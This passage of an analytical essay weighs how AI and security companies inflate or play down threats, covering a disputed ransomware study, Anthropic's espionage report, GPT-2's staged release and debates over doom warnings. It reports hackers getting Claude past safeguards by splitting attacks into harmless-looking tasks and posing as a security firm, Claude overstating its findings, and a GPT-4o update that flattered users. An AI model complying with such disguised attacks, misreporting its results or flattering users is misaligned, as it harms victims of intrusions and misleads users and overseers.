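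Brito and Watkins examined similar claims in US policy in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011). They borrowed a definition from political science, in which threat inflation is an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Their main examples were a 2008 report by a CSIS commission and *Cyber War*, a 2010 book by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake. They argued that both works warned of catastrophe but mostly offered evidence of milder harms, such as spying, stolen e-mail and websites knocked offline for a while. When evidence of worse harms was missing, officials tended to say that it was secret. Brito and Watkins compared this with the run-up to the Iraq war and asked the government to declassify its evidence. They also warned that contractors and members of Congress stood to gain from new security budgets, much as they do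 from military ones.

Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours less regulation, so they had their own leanings. Some of what they doubted also happened later. Hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, and the NotPetya attack followed eighteen months later. Neither event shows that the warnings of 2008 and 2010 rested on good evidence at the time, and Brito and Watkins were reasonable to ask for that evidence either way.

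### Victims who keep quiet

Firms that suffer an attack, by contrast, have an incentive to hide it. Disclosure can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, and if the firms say nothing, outsiders may never find out.

In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a gang that used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For seven months the bureau could see whom the gang had attacked. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director at the time, said that only about 20% of those victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

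The attacks that companies conceal may also be more severe than those they disclose. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month a withheld one was discovered. Amir, Levi and Livne estimate that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought it about 40% likely. Disclosure theory predicts roughly this behavior when investors are unsure whether a company has anything to hide. Part of the larger fall may reflect investors' anger at the concealment, so the gap probably overstates the difference in severity.

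Anderson and colleagues had both problems in mind when they wrote, in a passage that Florêncio and Herley quote, that security vendors and law enforcement had an interest in "under- or over-reporting". There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out, since vendors mainly inflate the total while victims hide particular attacks, which are usually what a defender needs to know about.

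### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) is a working paper by two researchers at the MIT Sloan business school and two employees of the security company Safe Security. They collected 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. In the executive summary, this became the statement that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.

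The second statement does not follow from the first. The figure of 2,272 counts every attack by eight groups that the authors had labelled as users of AI. If a gang once asked a chatbot to edit a ransom note, this method would count all its attacks as AI-driven. The evidence for the labels was also weak, as the sources in the authors' footnotes show.

| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited for the group |
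|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security vendor's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security vendor's page on a single attack |
| Funksec | 74 | Security vendor's research on the group's alleged use of AI |

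Three-quarters of the total rests on general advisories about how each gang operates. To classify Akira's attacks from 2023 and 2024, Siegel and colleagues cited a prediction about 2025. Judging by the titles, only the source cited for Funksec is a study of the gang's own use of AI, and Funksec carried out fewer than 3% of the attacks. If the label is wrong for LockBit alone, the share falls from 81% to 52%. Elsewhere, Siegel and colleagues describe NotPetya and WannaCry, both from 2017, as AI-powered, although both spread automatically through a known flaw in Windows.

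Few readers checked the claims. Sivesind (2025) wrote in a trade publication, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data". People who tracked the gangs themselves later criticized the findings. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitored many of the groups and called the findings "almost complete nonsense", and Marcus Hutchins, who said he had laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the method.

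MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel, the lead author, told reporters that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The first and third points may well be right, but the second suggests that the paper had no reliable way to arrive at its percentage, which it gave to two decimal places.

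The claim went beyond what the paper's data supported. Safe Security sells tools for managing cyber risk, which gives it a motive to exaggerate the threat, and the paper told executives to "act decisively". But the evidence is equally consistent with carelessness.

Another security company, ESET, made a more innocent mistake in the same year when it announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware in circulation. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that the software was a prototype by university researchers, who recognised their work and came forward. Because ESET had found real software, other people could examine it and correct the story.

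### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, was harder for outsiders to check. The company had detected a hacking group using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and judged with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers built a framework that split each operation into small, harmless-looking tasks, and they told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic says Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

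The AI's share of the work depends heavily on what is counted. In two worked examples, Claude worked for one to six hours and a human for two to twenty minutes, which would put the AI's share of the time above 90%. But in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that humans did it. Including that work would lower the AI's share, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. Klein also said that without AI the operation would have needed a team of about ten people. That number is probably more useful to defenders, since it describes how much more one attacker can now do.

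Some public claims about the hacking campaign went beyond the evidence. Anthropic first said that the attackers made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few breaches.

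Many security specialists objected that they could not use or verify the report. Such reports normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them, but Anthropic published none. Beaumont added that the hackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had actually accelerated or how often humans had to intervene. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted the report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier about another group it believed was using AI. Volexity included its indicators and explained why it is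 hard to be confident that attackers are using AI.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had released such models and stood to lose from those rules. The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had advertised a model's skill at finding software flaws with an example in which the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the repair. This is a fair point about the company's record, but it rests on a single case.

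Klein replied that Anthropic had given the missing indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had sharing agreements. If so, only those recipients could check the claim, and the public could not question them. Their silence is mild evidence in Anthropic's favour. A recipient who found the indicators worthless might have said so, but firms that depend on private sharing have reasons not to embarrass a partner in public.

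Some of the report's content is also evidence against the charge that it was advertising. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had frequently overstated its findings, claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as secret discoveries. It called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A company that only wanted to impress would more likely have left that out. Uren (2025), an outside analyst, accepted the account in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* and saw a real gain in speed and scale for attackers who do not mind being noticed.

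Later evidence has made the general claim more believable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described suspected state groups, criminals and a lone activist all working in much the way the company had reported in 2025. This time it included indicators of compromise for several cases and, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, snippets of malicious code and prompts. Microsoft had independently described how the hackers in one case stole data through hotel Wi-Fi, which supports Anthropic's account of the intrusion but not necessarily of the AI's part in it.

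Google has reported something similar. According to Morris, in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, the company found China-linked hackers using AI agents to automate large parts of an intrusion, with some campaigns taking under six hours. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also gains if AI agents look powerful. Still, Google observed these attackers itself, and some of them ran open-source models in ways Anthropic could not have seen.

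None of these sources shows how common such attacks are. Anthropic stated that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable ones. Even the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026 are only those that one company caught. The public still cannot check the 80 to 90% figure for the original campaign.

### How far AI developers resemble security vendors

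Customers of security vendors and AI developers have to rely on the seller for much of the evidence of a threat, and they cannot tell a danger that somebody averted from one that never existed. An AI developer may also sell the remedy. Anthropic ended its espionage report by advising security teams to use AI for defence, and it gave Claude's usefulness for defence as the reason to keep releasing such models. Exaggeration can also suit security managers who want more money. Forrester, which sells advice to those managers, urged them in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* to use AI vendors' threat disclosures "as ammo for your strategic planning to get more budget".

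The analogy is weaker when an AI company warns about its own product. A security vendor warns about attacks by strangers, usually on software that somebody else wrote, and it gains if people believe the warning. When Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude, it was admitting that its own safeguards had failed. That could put off customers and attract regulators, so the admission was partly against Anthropic's interest. Forrester points out that security vendors reveal their own breaches only when forced to. It gives AI companies some credit for doing better, but still calls their disclosures marketing.

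A frontier developer therefore has both the vendor's reasons to make AI look formidable and the breached firm's reasons to keep quiet about what went wrong. Readers could at least guess whether McAfee's trillion-dollar figure was too high or too low, but they often can't do the same with a developer's report. The direction of the error isn't always obvious with vendors either, since they may want to play down an AI model that could replace their products. The vendors that later disputed Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos may have had this motive.

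Outsiders are also less able to correct a developer. Beaumont and Hutchins could dismiss the ransomware paper because they had watched the same gangs, and several companies usually have copies of the same malicious software. Only Anthropic had the full record of what the hackers asked Claude to do. The victims could see what happened on their own networks but not how much of it a human had typed. Forrester treats this exclusive access as a reason to value the developers' reports, since nobody else could have written them. It also means that a mistaken or exaggerated report could go uncorrected for a long time.

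## How warning of danger can benefit an AI company

Most industries play down the dangers of what they sell. Cigarette makers spent decades calling for more research, and nuclear companies always minimised the risk of an accident, as Kayser-Bril points out in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). AI executives do the opposite when they say their products could one day wipe out humanity.

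Critics have proposed four ways that warning of danger could benefit an AI company. The warnings could make its product sound powerful, lead to strict rules that hurt smaller rivals, draw attention away from present harms to distant ones, or earn it a reputation for caution that attracts staff, customers and officials. These explanations predict different behaviour, and some fit the record better than others, although people often call all four "marketing".

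### Danger as an advertisement

In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and advertises a technology's claimed power. Vinsel mostly criticized academics and journalists for adopting the boosters' picture of a world-changing invention and replacing the promised benefits with horrors. Others have since applied the idea to companies that warn about their own technology.

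Warning that AI could end civilisation can help sell it, because customers will assume that such a powerful technology can also handle everyday tasks like e-mail. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) allows that the risk may be real and the fear sincere, but thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it.

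Most companies selling AI don't try to frighten people, as they would if fear sold it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, looked for Chinese counterparts to the American executives' essays on catastrophe and concluded that such essays were not being written in China.

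The timing of the warnings gives mixed support to the theory that they serve as advertising. In 2024, while Anthropic was raising money, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on how well things could go with AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wrote an optimistic essay that year, and it did not mention extinction. In 2026 the warnings grew louder as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public, which fits the theory much better.

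Serazio's own research provides some evidence against it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. The advertisers evidently don't expect warnings of extinction to attract consumers. Investors may react differently, though, and news coverage of a warning reaches them at no cost to the company.

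Many people who worry about AI use it anyway. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, and 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose. The poll did not ask about extinction, and it can't show that worry attracts customers.

A warning about a particular model is more likely to work as an advertisement, because it tells buyers what the model can do.

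### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and did so more coherently than earlier models. OpenAI published a research paper and a model about a twelfth the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

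OpenAI said that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. The announcement was about misuse by people and did not warn of extinction, but newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Many researchers complained that OpenAI was seeking publicity and preventing others from checking its work.

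OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, while it and outside partners studied how people might misuse them.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

In August two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model. They estimated that the computing had cost about $50,000. After that, OpenAI could protect very little by delaying its own release. When it released the full model on 5 November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version half its size, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

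The people responsible for GPT-2's release later disagreed about whether their caution had been justified. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI described the release as more cautious than the model's apparent power required. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He thought that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but that nobody could have known this in 2019, and that it was sensible to release the model in steps and learn from each. OpenAI had an interest in its later judgment too, because by 2025 it was releasing models quickly and benefited if its earlier caution looked excessive.

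OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, at least in the short term, but that does not mean OpenAI deliberately exaggerated the danger. It described how people could misuse the model, and no evidence has emerged that it privately believed otherwise. The delay in releasing the model is only weak evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI had no product to sell and so lost no revenue by waiting. OpenAI did gain far more attention than language models usually attracted at the time. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, but there is no evidence that the warning influenced that decision.

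### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry instead of the public. A large company can gain even from a rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its rivals a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 40% for one with sales of $50 million.

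Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, lists incentives for doomsaying in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He begins by saying that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those that release open models. He also points out that people who want to sell compliance services gain from compliance rules. Ng discloses that he strongly favours open source, and he funds AI start-ups, which such rules could hurt.

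Writers who would disagree about most regulation suspect that warnings of danger can benefit AI companies. Stoller (2026), who campaigns against monopolies, worries in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the people building AI will decide how governments control it. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), argues from a libertarian position that fear of superintelligence is making AI more consolidated and less transparent. Both outcomes could follow even if every warning were sincere.

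If the companies wanted regulatory capture, they would support licences and limits on open models, and oppose exemptions for small firms. The best evidence that they want it is Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, when he proposed that the government license the most capable models. But he also asked the government not to slow down start-ups and open-source projects.

A better test of the capture theory came the next year with SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train, a threshold that spared most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then gave the amended bill cautious support. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition is consistent with wanting rules only for others, but also with disliking rules in general. Anthropic's support fits the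 capture theory less well, because the bill would have bound Anthropic itself. The bill might have hurt Meta more, though, since Meta gives its models away and cannot easily control what people do with the copies.

So the companies clearly have a motive, but the record doesn't show that they invented or exaggerated catastrophic risk to get such rules.

### Attention drawn away from present harms

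Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the harms automated systems already cause, makes the fullest case that talk of extinction is a diversion. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models, but none of the executives who signed the call paused. Politicians at the time were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the EU's AI Act. American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But in September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an industry-backed statement about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Bender says the companies are telling people to "look over here" rather than at environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

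This theory predicts that people who hear about extinction will care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They were still more worried about the present harms than about catastrophe.

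These were ordinary people answering questions shortly after reading a text, whereas Kayser-Bril is talking about how politicians spend their time over several years. The AI Act is a closer test, and it does not support the theory well. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, after a year of extinction warnings, they kept its rules against discriminatory systems and added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission did propose delaying and loosening parts of the Act, but not until November 2025, and it cited competitiveness and simpler rules. The warnings may still have crowded out other laws that nobody proposed, which would be very hard to detect.

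### A reputation for caution

Ng also describes a company that presents itself as a saviour by telling the public, "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!" If this strategy is profitable, one would expect a developer to advertise its caution, and employees worried about AI risk to prefer working there.

The best evidence that warning of danger helps a company is in recruitment. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's fast growth could account for much of that difference, and SignalFire's figures do not separate the effect of growth from the appeal of the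 company's warnings about AI.

A company that warns governments about AI may be invited to advise them, but it may also antagonize officials. Anthropic's prospectus lists political consequences among the risks to its business. Rivals, too, may resent the implication that they are less careful, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did when he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in 2026.

A company that wanted only a reputation for caution would choose precautions that placed little burden on it. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He called for common safety standards, limits on the pace of progress, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, judged these proposals "relatively toothless". But a company that sincerely feared being overtaken by a more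 reckless rival might also ask everyone to slow down together instead of stopping alone. And a reputation for caution is hard to keep without some real caution, so wanting one may lead a company to act more safely as well as to warn more about danger.

### Alexander's reply to the critics

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), calling all their stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb. Alexander is not neutral, because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe.

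His main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. He reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number and says all the researchers had published at leading AI venues.

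The answers depend on the question's wording. In the 2023 round, which was very similar, each researcher got one of three versions at random. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the most general one: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" such an outcome? The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A version about humans failing to control AI had a median of 10%, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. A group of people with carefully worked-out estimates would not rate the narrower event as more likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the question, so "over half" was true of only some wordings in 2023.

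In 2023, 15% of about 20,000 researchers responded. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this produced the result. The invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome, 5%, as everyone else. Researchers in industry and in universities both had medians of at least 5%. The overall median was already the same in 2016, before GPT-2 or Anthropic existed, so it is difficult to see how corporate publicity could have caused it.

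The survey is therefore good evidence that concern extends well beyond the companies, but much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer as the rest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about basic AI safety concepts.

Researchers also seem to worry more about other things. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a British team asked thousands of them to describe their concerns in their own words, and the answers were mostly about more immediate social problems. Both surveys can be right, because someone may put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked and otherwise rarely think about it.

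Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Bengio is a university professor, but Hinton worked for Google for ten years before leaving in 2023 to speak freely. Paul Christiano, another of Alexander's examples, used to work at OpenAI. So did Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). They no longer have an employer to promote, but they may have formed their views among the same colleagues. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the insiders mean what they say but objects that nearly all of the AI safety community belongs to one subculture, the Rationalists. If he is right, agreement among these experts is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views independently.

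### Who joins a laboratory, and what sincerity proves

Alexander's best point is about the leaders' history. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked publicly about the danger of an arms race between developers. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The idea that AI could cause human extinction is also older than the AI industry, although Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents it as a story the industry has imposed. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

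These men therefore did not invent their fear to sell a product, but they were not a random sample of experts either. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible has little reason to found or join a company trying to build it, and someone who thinks it is possible but far too dangerous may stay away. The people who remain tend to believe that AI will be immensely powerful and that it is better for them to build it than for others to. Companies full of such people would issue warnings whether or not the danger was real, so their warnings are weaker evidence of danger.

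Survey results about AI can depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard put the chance of catastrophe at 50.5% on average before anyone had spoken, about three times the researchers' mean.

Sincere fear of AI can even lead a company to the most profitable course. In another essay, *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues that worried employees should not feel obliged to quit, because if the race cannot be stopped, humanity's best chance may be for safety-minded companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this amounts to saying that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. Whoever is right, a company that sincerely follows Alexander's reasoning can act much like one that cares only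 about money.

A sincere person can also choose when to mention a fear. Altman toned the danger down when he testified to Congress in 2023. He listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other concerns but left out the threat he had described in 2015, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page accompanying a book that argues for halting the race to superintelligence. Ng describes how a person's warnings can also grow stronger without any dishonesty. Someone gives a mild warning, receives attention and praise, gives a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent.

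Alexander's argument that a deliberate plot would be foolish is persuasive. Telling the world that a product might kill everyone invites regulation and public hostility, and most large technology companies have avoided saying so about their own. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and this one is less foolish for a young company. In 2019, OpenAI needed recruits and investors and had no customers to scare off.

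Most of the critics' arguments also don't depend on a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than planned it together, and Serazio says the sales pitch may be unintentional. Alexander has refuted the claim that the companies made the danger up, but not the claim that they talk about it more when it suits them.

### Employees who gave up money

Several people have made sacrifices to leave frontier developers and warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on such agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo did not know this when he refused, so it doesn't weaken the signal. He now has a professional interest in alarm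 because he runs a non-profit that warns about AI, but he acquired that interest after he had risked the money.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives". He wrote in a post that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post had received 24 million views by the time Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. Coxon also wrote that executives tended to soften their language in the press and that he heard the same people express fear in private. If so, they believed the danger was greater than they said publicly.

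Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, notes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Shares at technology companies usually vest gradually, so he probably gave up mostly future pay rather than shares he already owned. That is still a real sacrifice, because he could have stayed. Coxon had also done the same kind of work at OpenAI, and his three years at the two companies gave him more experience to draw on than Bode's figure suggests.

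Resignations like these are strong evidence that the people resigning believe their warnings, since few would give up so much to advertise a company they were leaving. They are weaker evidence that the warnings are true. If a developer had 3,000 employees and a harmless technology, and each employee had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of becoming alarmed enough to quit in public, there would still be about a 95% chance of at least one such resignation in any given year. An observer learns more from how many people leave, how senior they are and what they say they saw than from the fact that someone resigned.

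After Coxon's post, Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, suspects a coordinated effort to publicise the resignation. Coordination would explain why so many people spoke in the same week, but not why employees were willing to embarrass their employers.

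### A motive does not make a claim false

Philosophers consider it a fallacy to reject a claim merely because the speaker gains by making it. A locksmith profits if a homeowner believes that the front door doesn't lock, but the owner can still try the door. On its book page, If Anyone Builds It applies this point to AI, saying that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Ng believes the danger is mostly science fiction, but he agrees that motives don't settle the question. After listing the incentives for doomsaying, he writes that motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about the merits of a policy.

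The same applies to people who offer reassurance. Alexander mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, who is not worried about AI risk, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This is a reason not to take LeCun's word about the risk, but it doesn't weaken his arguments.

A company's motives matter when listeners have only its word to go on. If an observer decides that the company would have issued the same warning whether or not its model was dangerous, they should keep their earlier estimate of the danger and not lower it because of the company's motive.

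## How silence and reassurance can benefit an AI company

AI developers also have the usual commercial reasons to make their products look safe. Products that seem less risky can sell faster and face fewer lawsuits and lighter rules, and a company can often create that impression by saying nothing. Silence is harder to dispute than an exaggerated warning because people seldom notice that nobody ran a test.

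The gain from faster sales is the easiest to estimate. If a developer expects a new model to bring in $6 billion a year, every extra month of safety testing postpones $500 million of revenue, and a rival may permanently win some of the waiting customers. Most tests cost far less to run than a month's delay, so a developer trying to save money gains most by skipping the ones that might delay the release.

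Lawsuits give a company a reason to avoid learning about the dangers of its products. American plaintiffs often use a company's own records to argue that it knew about a danger and failed to act. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. A company without such a system would have fewer records for plaintiffs to use, but it would also be less able to protect its users, and it might still lose in court if it should have known about the danger.

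Legislators, for their part, are unlikely to write rules about incidents they have never heard of.

### How companies make a risk look smaller

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and afterwards explained that its pre-release checks had not included a test for this behaviour. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial liked it. This looks more like carelessness than concealment, but the company had tested whether customers liked the product more thoroughly than whether it was good for them.

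A developer can also decide that a model does not need a public safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, although it advertised the model as better at coding than GPT-4o. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may have been a fair description, but OpenAI would have had to write the report, and it also decided whether one was needed.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. It had previously promised to report on the safety of its significant models, though it called this first release experimental. By the time a late report appears, customers have already chosen the product and journalists are covering the next one.

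A narrow definition of "incident" can keep an event out of public view even when a company has a policy of disclosing incidents. If the term covers only security breaches, for instance, a model's misbehavior does not count unless the model breaks into something. OpenAI made roughly this distinction in the case of the German wiki.

The agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI is the best-documented attempt by a frontier developer to restrict what people may say. According to Kelsey Piper's report in Vox in May 2024, it required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. The agreement also prohibited signatories from revealing that it existed.

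That last condition made the agreement especially misleading. Former employees' silence revealed little because they had promised not to criticise OpenAI, but an observer who didn't know about the promise would have taken the silence as mild evidence that they had nothing alarming to say.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the threat in the exit papers, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares, though his signature does not prove that he had read those clauses. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from their promises.

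Staff may also keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October 2026 to protect whistleblowers after OpenAI fired safety researchers. Whatever the reasons for such dismissals, they may make remaining staff more cautious.

### Lobbying and political spending

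Companies sometimes describe a risk differently to legislators than they do in public. In 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation, TIME obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous year. In it, OpenAI argued against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act and wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The two positions are compatible, since Altman was mostly talking about much stronger future models, while the paper concerned a product that OpenAI was already selling.

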